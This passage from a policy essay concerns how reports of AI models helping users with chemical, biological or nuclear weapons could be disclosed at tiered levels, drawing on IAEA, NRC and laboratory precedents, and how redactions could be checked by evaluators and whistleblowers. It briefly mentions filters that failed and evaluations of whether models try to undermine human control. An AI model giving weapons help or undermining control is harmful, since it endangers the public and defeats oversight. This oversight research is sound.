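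Before sharing reports with the federal government, states would have to settle how the copies would be protected from public disclosure. California's exemption from public records requests applies only to California's agencies, so a copy held by a federal agency would depend on federal exemptions for trade secrets, law enforcement records and similar material. These would probably protect the dangerous parts of most reports, but a written agreement before the first transfer would be safer than settling the question after a journalist has requested a report.

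Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for sharing reports with allies. The European AI Office will receive reports that could help protect Americans. Because the EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail than the state laws do, the US government might learn more about an American company's model from the EU than from California. Britain's AI Security Institute could help interpret what the reports show about a model's abilities.

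Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if the two sides have agreed on adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena present such agreements as an opportunity, but the agreements still have to be negotiated.

The choice of recipient could complicate that work, because the provision refers to "regulatory authorities". CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models but do not regulate them, so the Commission might doubt whether it could send them confidential reports. A new Commerce Department regulator, like those proposed in the pending bills, would fit the wording much better.

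## Publishing one incident at several levels of detail

Tiered disclosure means releasing different amounts of detail about one incident to different recipients. An FBI agent looking for a chemist with a toxin needs the chemist's name and address. A developer checking its own filter needs to know how another company's filter failed, and a voter needs neither. The GAO auditors used a simple form of tiered disclosure when they shared their findings with the chatbots' makers on request but identified the chatbots only by letter in the published results.

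Anyone designing such a system has to set three variables for each version of the report:

- Recipient: who gets this version.
- Detail: what the version contains.
- Delay: how long the recipient waits for it. The delay can be a fixed period, such as 60 days, or can last until something happens, such as the repair of a filter.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared incident reporting in nine American industries. It found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because a company that fears a fine will volunteer less. Tiered disclosure eases this conflict, since other developers can get the technical lesson without the company's name while the regulator gets both. Some conflict remains because the company knows, whichever version it is writing, that the regulator will read one of them.

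### Lost and stolen radioactive material

Since 1995 the IAEA has run the Incident and Trafficking Database, in which states voluntarily record cases of lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023), the reporting form has two parts. Part 1 gives the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened.

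Participating states normally receive both parts, and international organisations receive only Part 1. The reporting state can restrict Part 2 if it is sensitive, and other states then see only Part 1 until the restriction ends. At most five people per country can log in. The public gets yearly totals.

An AI incident form could copy this division. The reporting state separates the sensitive material while writing, so nobody has to redact the report in a hurry when another organisation asks for it.

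Even the totals are useful. States recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. These figures can show a government that it should guard shipments better without revealing the routes to thieves.

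Totals can also mislead. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of older cases. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything, and the total does not show whether the other 111 had no incidents or left some unreported.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because police can recover a stolen radioactive source, but nobody can take back a chatbot's answer. Combining many states' cases into totals also hides which state each case came from, but there are too few frontier developers for totals to give them the same anonymity. The IAEA did not design the database for emergency use, so a similar system for AI incidents would also need a faster channel for emergencies.

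### Security at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its deadlines by urgency. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, a nuclear plant must call the commission:

- within 15 minutes of starting its response to an imminent or actual attack
- within one hour of discovering an attempt to steal nuclear material
- within four hours of discovering that an intruder has tried to enter a protected area
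- within eight hours of discovering certain weaknesses that could let someone in unnoticed.

A written report must follow within 60 days for most of these events, according to the NRC's *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2023).

The 15-minute call needs to cover only the plant's name, the type of attack and whether it is still going on. Classified details normally have to go over a secure line. If that line is down, the plant must still call on time but leave out the classified details. The same rule would suit an AI company that finds a possible nuclear secret in its logs.

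The public sees much less about security events than about others. The NRC keeps an online archive of event notices going back to 1999, but since a 2004 decision it has withheld the details of security findings and published only the cover letters of the inspection reports. It also publishes yearly totals. The NRC counted 64 findings from 162 security inspections in 2025, compared with 168 findings from 184 inspections in 2023. For the 2023 report, it also produced a version for official use only, with more detail on each finding.

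Readers can see that findings fell by more than half, but not at which plants. POGO (2008), a group that monitors the federal government, asked what someone living near the Indian Point plant in New York could learn from such a report if it did not name the plant. A hospital choosing between two AI models would have the same complaint about a summary that did not name the models. The commission has also sometimes withheld too much, as when it kept a uranium spill at Erwin, Tennessee, from the public for about a year.

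AI companies could not easily meet deadlines as short as these. An attack on a nuclear plant is usually obvious, but a reviewer may need days to decide what a conversation means. Most AI reviewers also lack the security clearances and secure telephones that staff have at nuclear plants handling classified information.

### Dangerous pathogens in laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and the programme passes reports of thefts and losses to the FBI. The law also requires a yearly report to Congress. The activist group Judicial Watch obtained one of these, the programme's *Report to Congress* (2021), through a records request. The programme also publishes an annual report, which gives counts without naming the laboratories.

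For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. A "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory, for instance through a needle injury. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill. In 2023, the program received 215 reports of releases, and one worker fell ill.

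A summary of AI incidents would need similar explanations. If a state announced "nine toxin incidents", readers would want to know in how many the model had answered. They would also want the summary sooner than the 2024 laboratory figures, which did not come out until September 2025.

Unlike a laboratory, which can count its vials and notice that one is missing, an AI company has no inventory of dangerous answers, so the number of incidents it finds depends partly on how hard it looks. If that number rises from five to ten, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more reviewers.

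### Software flaws

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells the company that makes it, and publishes the details after a fixed period, such as 90 days. The company has until then to repair the flaw. Without a deadline, it could keep its customers ignorant indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

Delaying publication works for software flaws because the vendor can patch them, and once customers have installed the patch, the published details are of little use to an attacker. But a working method for making a pathogen could be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published.

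A report on an AI weapons incident may describe both a failed filter and a scientific method, which need different rules. The description of the filter can be given a publication date, but the method should not have one. Publishing the description may still be a problem if the company has released the model's weights, because people who downloaded an old version can keep using it without the repair.

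### Aviation reports and coarse categories

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 European aviation regulation that has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. The regulation requires authorities to remove identities from the reports and generally protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment.

Because there are only a few AI companies, removing names from a report would do little to hide which one sent it, but it could protect people inside the company. A reviewer who overlooked a warning might describe the mistake more candidly if the report left out their name. The regulator could still know which company sent the report and hold that company responsible.

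In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a way to protect privacy in reports on AI agents that attackers have compromised. Standard reports would avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain several incidents. This approach also suits weapons incidents well, though the researchers did not design it for that purpose. Someone who only ticks "biological" and "partial help" cannot accidentally reveal a technique, as they might when writing a paragraph about a toxin.

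The categories have to be detailed enough to be useful but not so detailed that each incident is unique. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year and every combination of categories is equally likely. If there are k possible combinations, the expected number of incidents that share a combination with no other is:

40 × (1 − 1/k)^39

| Facts published about each incident | Combinations | Incidents expected to stand alone |
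|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of weapon, three levels of help | 12 | 1 |
| The same, plus the quarter of the year | 48 | 18 |
| The same, plus three types of user | 144 | 30 |

Adding two harmless-looking facts raises the number of unique incidents from one to 30. Someone who knows a little about one of those 30, perhaps from a news story, could identify it in the list. In practice, some combinations would be more common than others, and a single nuclear case might stand out even in the simplest version.

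An agency could hide small counts, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people who know the publication rules can exploit them. Suppose an agency hides every count below three. A company that files two false reports in one category and then sees a published count of three knows there was exactly one other incident. A company with two genuine incidents could learn the same thing without lying. This is another reason to publish only a few broad categories.

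Different agencies would also have to use the same categories. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. If California counted "partial help" and New York counted "significant help", nobody could add their totals.

However, categories are a poor way to describe something new. If a model helped a user in a way that nobody had foreseen, the most important fact would not fit any category. Specialists would still need a written account, so coarse categories are best for the most widely distributed versions of the report.

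### One incident, five versions

Suppose that on a Monday morning a developer's classifier flags a conversation about a toxin. A trained reviewer finds that the model answered some of the user's questions before a filter stopped it. The user claims to have a laboratory. By noon the company has banned the account, and no one is known to have been hurt.

No state law now in force or due to take effect in January would require a report. The table therefore assumes a lower reporting threshold and a federal regulator that receives every report. It also assumes the company has a secure way to reach specialists with security clearances.

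| Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police (the FBI) | The user's identity and location, what the user claimed to have, and a warning that the model gave some help | The model's answers, unless investigators need them | Monday, as soon as the reviewer has confirmed the danger |
| Cleared specialists | The whole conversation | The user's name | Monday, over the secure channel |
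| Regulator | The company, model and date, the kind of weapon, the level of help, the type of safeguard failure and the company's response | The user's name and the model's answers | A short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 60 days |
| Other developers | Signs that might identify the same user, and later a description of the safeguard failure | The toxin, the answers and the company's name | The signs once the FBI agrees, and the description once the company has repaired the fault |
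| Public | One more case in a count, and later the company's name and a short account | The toxin, the answers, the user and how the filter failed | The count after the end of the quarter, and the rest after a year |

The FBI needs to find the user quickly, and its agents can do that without the chemical details. Giving them only the facts they need limits the number of copies of the dangerous answers. If prosecutors later bring charges, they can ask for the conversation.

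By Wednesday the specialists might conclude that the answers were correct but left out a difficult step. They should tell the regulator and the FBI that the model gave "partial help" but should not name the step. The regulator can then categorize the incident correctly, and anyone who stole its files would not learn which step the user was missing.

The identifying details shared with other developers might include the user's payment details or network address. If a developer searches its records and finds that the user has opened an account with it, it can alert the FBI and block further dangerous requests without knowing which toxin the user wanted or which company sent the warning.

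The regulator uses the next 60 days to find out why the filter stopped some questions but not others. If it doubts the company's account, it can ask the specialists to check that account against the conversation, so its own staff do not have to store the answers.

After the quarter ends, the public count of cases in which a model gave partial help rises by one. A year after the incident, the regulator publishes a few sentences about it. It might report that a named company's model gave partial help to a user who asked about a toxin, that the company banned the user and told the authorities the same day, and that the company has since repaired its filter. A legislator could compare this with the company's earlier claims about its safeguards. An attacker would learn that an old model once gave partial help with an unnamed substance.

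The one-year delay is a judgment call. It would give the company time to repair the fault, and the managers responsible would probably still be there to answer questions. A shorter delay might be enough if the regulator had confirmed the repair.

Preparing five versions takes more work than preparing one, and the versions might contradict each other. The company can reduce both problems by writing a single record in two parts, like the IAEA's form, and taking each version from it. It should also expect some readers to combine versions. For example, a rival that received the private warning could match it to the public account a year later and learn who sent it, though this would matter little by then.

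### A flaw that every developer shares

The plan is harder to follow if other companies' filters share the weakness that made the filter fail, because those companies need the description before anyone has fixed the problem. The company that found the weakness should warn them privately at once, even though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Suppose that five developers receive the warning and repair their filters after 5, 12, 20, 35 and 140 days. If the regulator waits for the last repair before letting anyone publish the details, one company delays publication by more than three months. If it allows publication after 90 days, attackers can use the details against that company's model for the remaining 50 days.

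If the regulator published a list of companies that had finished their repairs, anyone could work out which company had not. Announcing on day 90 only that the weakness existed and that at least one repair was unfinished, then releasing the details and names on day 140, would be safer.

That announcement would put little pressure on the slowest company. The threat of publication pushes software vendors to act, but here a company might ignore the threat, expecting the regulator not to publish because the public would bear most of the harm. The regulator would need another way to enforce its deadline, such as a daily fine or an order to stop the model from answering certain biology questions until the repair was done.

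### A user under secret investigation

Suppose the FBI already suspects the user and wants to watch without the user noticing. A ban would reveal that somebody had read the conversation, but the company cannot keep giving the user dangerous answers. It might leave the account open and send the risky questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with restricted biology requests on Fable 5. The company would have to do this without showing the user a notice.

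Under the IAEA's guidelines, when a case is under judicial investigation, a state might promptly share a minimum of facts, such as those in Part 1, and add sensitive details later. An AI developer could similarly tell the regulator at once that an incident had occurred and mark the information about the user as restricted.

Information about the safeguard does not need the same delay. Other developers can learn how the filter failed without knowing who got past it, as long as the description does not reveal the user's questions. If the FBI could hold back the whole report, a three-year investigation would also keep the company's mistake secret for three years.

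Withholding the user's details from other developers is risky because the user could get the missing step from another model. The FBI could instead tell a few trusted contacts at those companies what signs to watch for and ask them to report the account without banning it. Every extra contact might tip off the user, so whether to do this depends on how close the user seems to be to having a weapon.

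Even the public count could reveal the investigation if it contained only one toxin case that quarter. The regulator could leave the case out and add it later, but it would need to list late additions separately. Otherwise readers might mistake them for a sudden increase, as they could with the IAEA's figures for 2025. The restriction should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the FBI asks to renew it.

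### A false alarm about a real scientist

Finally, the user might be a toxicologist developing an antidote. By the time the specialists realise this, the FBI has the toxicologist's name and several companies may have blocked the account. One reviewer's mistake could shut the toxicologist out of most of the best models.

The NRC's rules let a plant retract a notification, for example after police find that nobody had malevolent intent. The plant must call again and explain the retraction. An AI company should have to do the same, and its retraction should go to everyone who received the original warning. The company should also restore the account and tell the scientist which other companies it had warned.

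Leaving the name out of those warnings would not fully protect the scientist. The IAEA keeps personal information out of its incident reports, but a developer can block someone by payment card number as effectively as by name. Other developers should therefore use the signs only to find accounts for a trained reviewer to examine, and should delete the signs after a retraction.

When a company withdraws a report, the public count should keep the case and mark it as withdrawn. If companies reported 12 incidents and later withdrew nine, readers would learn that the reviewers were accusing too many innocent people. They could not learn this if the regulator reduced the total to three.

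Some cases, like the chikungunya grant application that Anthropic blocked, may never have a clear answer. The IAEA (2025) counts such cases separately. Of the 147 incidents that states reported in 2024, it classed three as probably linked to trafficking or malicious use and 123 as unconnected, and it did not have enough information to decide on the other 21. A count of AI incidents should also have an "undetermined" category, so that a regulator does not have to label a scientist dangerous or cleared before it knows which is true.

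## Who checks a decision to withhold

A company may have a good reason to delete a paragraph from an incident report, but the people who decide that a detail is too dangerous to publish are often the people it would embarrass, and outsiders cannot judge a reason they are not allowed to see. Suppose two companies each remove the description of a failed filter. One removes it because the filter is still broken, while the other repaired its filter months ago and wants to hide that it had ignored three warnings from its staff. If both write "removed for public safety", a reader cannot tell which company had the good reason.

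Honest people also withhold too much. An official who releases a detail that later helps an attacker may lose their job, whereas hardly anyone gets into trouble for keeping a harmless document secret.

### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, made reactor fuel for the US Navy and converted weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial power plants. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a transfer line onto the floor. A supervisor noticed a yellow liquid "running into a hallway" from under a door, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*.

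Highly enriched uranium can start a chain reaction if enough of it collects in one place. This could have happened in two places, one of them an old elevator shaft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought such a reaction would probably have killed at least one worker or made them seriously ill. The spill hurt nobody, but the plant closed for seven months.

The public heard nothing about the spill because of a decision the commission had made two years earlier. In 2004 the Energy Department's naval reactors office found protected information about Nuclear Fuel Services' Navy work on the commission's website. The commission responded by sealing every document about the company and about BWX Technologies in Virginia, the only other company licensed to make and hold highly enriched uranium. It removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and marked them "Official Use Only", along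 with papers about the policy itself. The spill happened on the commercial side of the plant, but the policy covered every document about the company, regardless of content.

The policy even hid people's right to object. After its investigation the commission changed the plant's licence, and the public had 20 days to request a hearing, but nobody did. Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which summarises a *New York Times* article, notes that the document announcing this right was also stamped "official use only".

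The spill became public because the commission must also report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress each year. The commissioners held a special vote to name the site in that report despite the secrecy policy. The Associated Press revealed the policy in May 2007. In July, two congressmen, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, wrote that the commission was right to withhold sensitive security information but had gone "far beyond this narrow objective".

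By then the commission had begun to relax its secrecy. On 22 June it told its staff to reconsider what they withheld about the two plants. In July it released the licence order and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting, and opened a new 20-day period for hearing requests, according to NRC (2007). A memorandum of 31 August directed the release of sensitive but unclassified documents about both plants, as the Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* reports.

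At the closed meeting, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that nobody wanted to publish security information that would help a terrorist, but that this was "entirely separate" from an event that could have killed a worker. The 2004 policy failed because it ignored this distinction, and California's blanket exemption for AI incident reports ignores it too. The spill became public because the commissioners named the plant, but Cal OES officials could not name a developer in their yearly summary, which must keep companies anonymous.

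### How often officials withhold too much

Several official reviews have tried to measure excessive classification. In 2006 the GAO, the investigative office that later tested the four chatbots, examined 111 classified documents from five offices in the Pentagon. It questioned the decision to classify 29 of them, or 26%. The auditors did not choose a representative sample, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the department.

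That same year the Information Security Oversight Office audited documents that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives. In a sample of 1,353, it found that 24% clearly did not qualify for secrecy and another 12% were questionable. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, gave a higher estimate in 2004, when she told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive.

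These figures partly support both sides. A quarter is a lot of needless secrecy, but most of the documents in both reviews did qualify. Nobody has measured the rate for AI weapons incidents. It could be higher, because companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, or lower, because the danger of a pathogen method is easier to see than that of an old diplomatic cable.

### Checks on government agencies

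A congressional committee can demand documents from an agency, and its members can read classified material without a security clearance. In an extreme case, a member can also make the material public, as Senator Mike Gravel did in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. But a committee's chair may not want to embarrass a president of the same party, and few committees employ anyone who can judge a claim about a virus.

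Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within and have broad access to their records. A 2010 law required many of them to check for excessive classification. They could find out whether an agency had withheld an AI incident report to hide its own slow response, but they have no general power to inspect a private developer. The president can also remove them, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

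When a federal agency refuses a records request, the requester can sue. The judge decides the question afresh and can read the documents in private. In 1974 Congress confirmed that this power covers classified records, after the Supreme Court had ruled that it did not. Judges usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of why a release would harm national security. A judge would have even less to decide under California's SB 53, which exempts incident reports as a category. The agency would have to show only that the document is such a report, not that releasing it would be dangerous.

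Expert boards can supply the knowledge that judges lack. Since the 1990s a panel of senior officials from several agencies has heard appeals against classification decisions, and it has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on. A second set of specialists therefore often disagrees with the first, although people tend to appeal the doubtful decisions, so the panel's release rate is a poor guide to classification in general. Appeals to the panel have waited years. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers was faster, but it could only advise.

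If secrecy expires unless an official renews it, the official has to justify keeping it, and no one has to complain for it to end. Under the main classification rules, most classified records become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and can keep the key design concepts of those weapons secret for more than 50 years. Restricted Data has no expiry date. An expiry date therefore suits facts such as when a company learned of a problem and what it did, but not the method a user was asking about.

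A published log lists the kinds of detail withheld and why. American courts have required something similar since 1973, when a federal appeals court ordered agencies to itemise the documents they withhold and justify each one. At Erwin, if the commission had listed the dates and general subjects of the papers it was sealing, a local reporter could have seen that something unusual had happened at the plant in March 2006. The main limit of a log is that the person withholding the information writes it. To be useful, an entry must say more than "technical detail" without naming the technique being withheld.

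### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these checks do not apply to AI companies. Nobody can file a records request with Anthropic, so outsiders depend largely on what it chooses to publish. It sometimes publishes embarrassing facts. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the lapse in its biological filters for contractors had lasted 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February. But readers could not know whether it had left out anything worse.

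In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six people from the nonprofit METR have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

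The first major test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

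In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the evidence in that report more than the evidence in the October assessment. Helping readers make this comparison is the most useful thing a redaction log can do, and it reveals no secrets.

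Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments they cannot examine. The argument is strong for questions such as how to measure the speed of AI research, where other researchers need the data to improve the method, but weaker for biology, where some of the evidence may be a working technique. Even in biology, evaluators could usually publish how they tested a model and how it scored.

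Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers, not that it could help an attacker. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

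Byrne's distinction is sound because a company that fears its competitors has little reason to withhold information from anyone else, unless it expects them to leak it. The exchange also shows that a legislature is in a weak position when it relies on a request. The committee would have found the refusal even harder to challenge if Anthropic had instead cited the danger of disclosing a biological detail.

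### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. All four can publish, but OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and can ask them to delay publication. The table lists each evaluator's task and a further limit on its work, and also includes METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can require redactions |
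| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers mainly that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
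| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told them, they can tell readers that it declined, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

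Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so someone other than the managers can compare them with the redacted version. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and the public will not learn what Transluce finds in the internal-only model it tests.

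Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. This could weaken a check on secrecy, because an unapproved employee may be the one who knows what a report leaves out. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

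CBRN weapons are largely outside these assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* focuses on models during training and internal use, whereas most weapons incidents involve outside users. METR's work at Anthropic concerns automated AI research. Anthropic has two other evaluators whose work is more relevant to these weapons. SecureBio specialises in biosecurity, and Accenture, a consulting firm, will test safeguards, which could include the filters for weapons questions. But Anthropic gives both of them less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

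Their independence is also in dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it has. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The complaint about authority is the most serious. Evaluators with friends at a company can still write a critical report, as METR's candour about the redactions suggests, but they are a poor safeguard if the company can dismiss them when it has something bad to hide.

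### What employees can report

An employee may know that a company's stated reason for secrecy is false. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how.

Every employee is protected when they tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore report a redaction that made a bad test result look good.

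A smaller group, defined in the law as "covered employees", can also report dangers when nobody has broken the law. Their jobs must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company, update them monthly on what the company has done and brief the board every quarter.

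The gaps are considerable for weapons incidents:

- Hiding a near miss is usually legal, because the state laws do not require a company to report one. An employee who wants to reveal it must therefore be a covered employee, and the law doesn't make clear who is.
- The danger must be specific and substantial, and must come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. LawAI contrasts this high threshold with New York, where existing protections cover significant harm to even one person.
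- Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Outside evaluators have none either.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer, which adds to the deterrent effect of the fine. A bigger weakness is that, as LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report if nobody has broken the law. As with incident reports, the attorney general may pass a covered employee's report on to other officials but does not have to, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

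These protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists, although the public learned about the ChatGPT poison cases from a newspaper. Caution is justified because an employee who sends a reporter a whole conversation about a toxin may do more harm than the company's secrecy did. But an employee who sends only the date and the company's response is also unprotected.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

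Investigators can also force a company to hand over its records. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach shows that an investigation can add to what the public knows. If the state's figures are right, the attorney general's questions brought to light some 50 further incidents, or at least their number. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details, so even legal pressure may not have produced a full account.

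Investigators have no reason to open a case about an incident that stays secret. California acted after the companies had already disclosed a breach. Investigations are also slow and may not end in publication. Under federal law, most documents that the Federal Trade Commission obtains by subpoena are exempt from public records requests, and judges often seal evidence that contains trade secrets. In a civil case involving nuclear secrets, the federal government could ask the court to exclude the evidence.

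Sealing evidence is sometimes the right result. A court can let a few lawyers and experts read a dangerous conversation, with penalties for leaking it, and then publish a judgment that describes only the company's conduct. This gives the public a verdict from someone who has seen the evidence and whom the company did not choose.

### The risk of another leak

Anyone who reviews a secret can also reveal it, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large AI company. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for running public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR does, is also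 an attractive target because it may hold secrets from all of them.

Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, and they use codenames. Companies can also keep the documents on their own premises. OpenAI, for example, will give Transluce's staff devices and a workspace on site, so they don't have to take copies away.

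A checker can also read less. Suppose a company has withheld several hundred details, a share p of them without good reason. Someone who reads k of them, chosen at random, will find at least one unjustified redaction with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share withheld without good reason | 5 details read | 10 details read | 20 details read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

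If companies withhold too much about as often as the two 2006 reviews suggest officials do, a checker who read ten withheld details would almost always discover it. The checker would need enough expertise to recognise a bad reason and a complete list to choose from, which is another reason to require a log. Sampling would probably miss a single hidden scandal, which an employee is more likely to expose.

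Showing the most dangerous material, such as a working method for making a pathogen, to even one more person may be too risky unless that person already has a clearance and a secure place to read it. But a checker often does not need that material. To discover that a company is hiding a filter failure it fixed months ago, a checker needs the date of the repair and the warnings from staff, which would not normally help anyone make a weapon.
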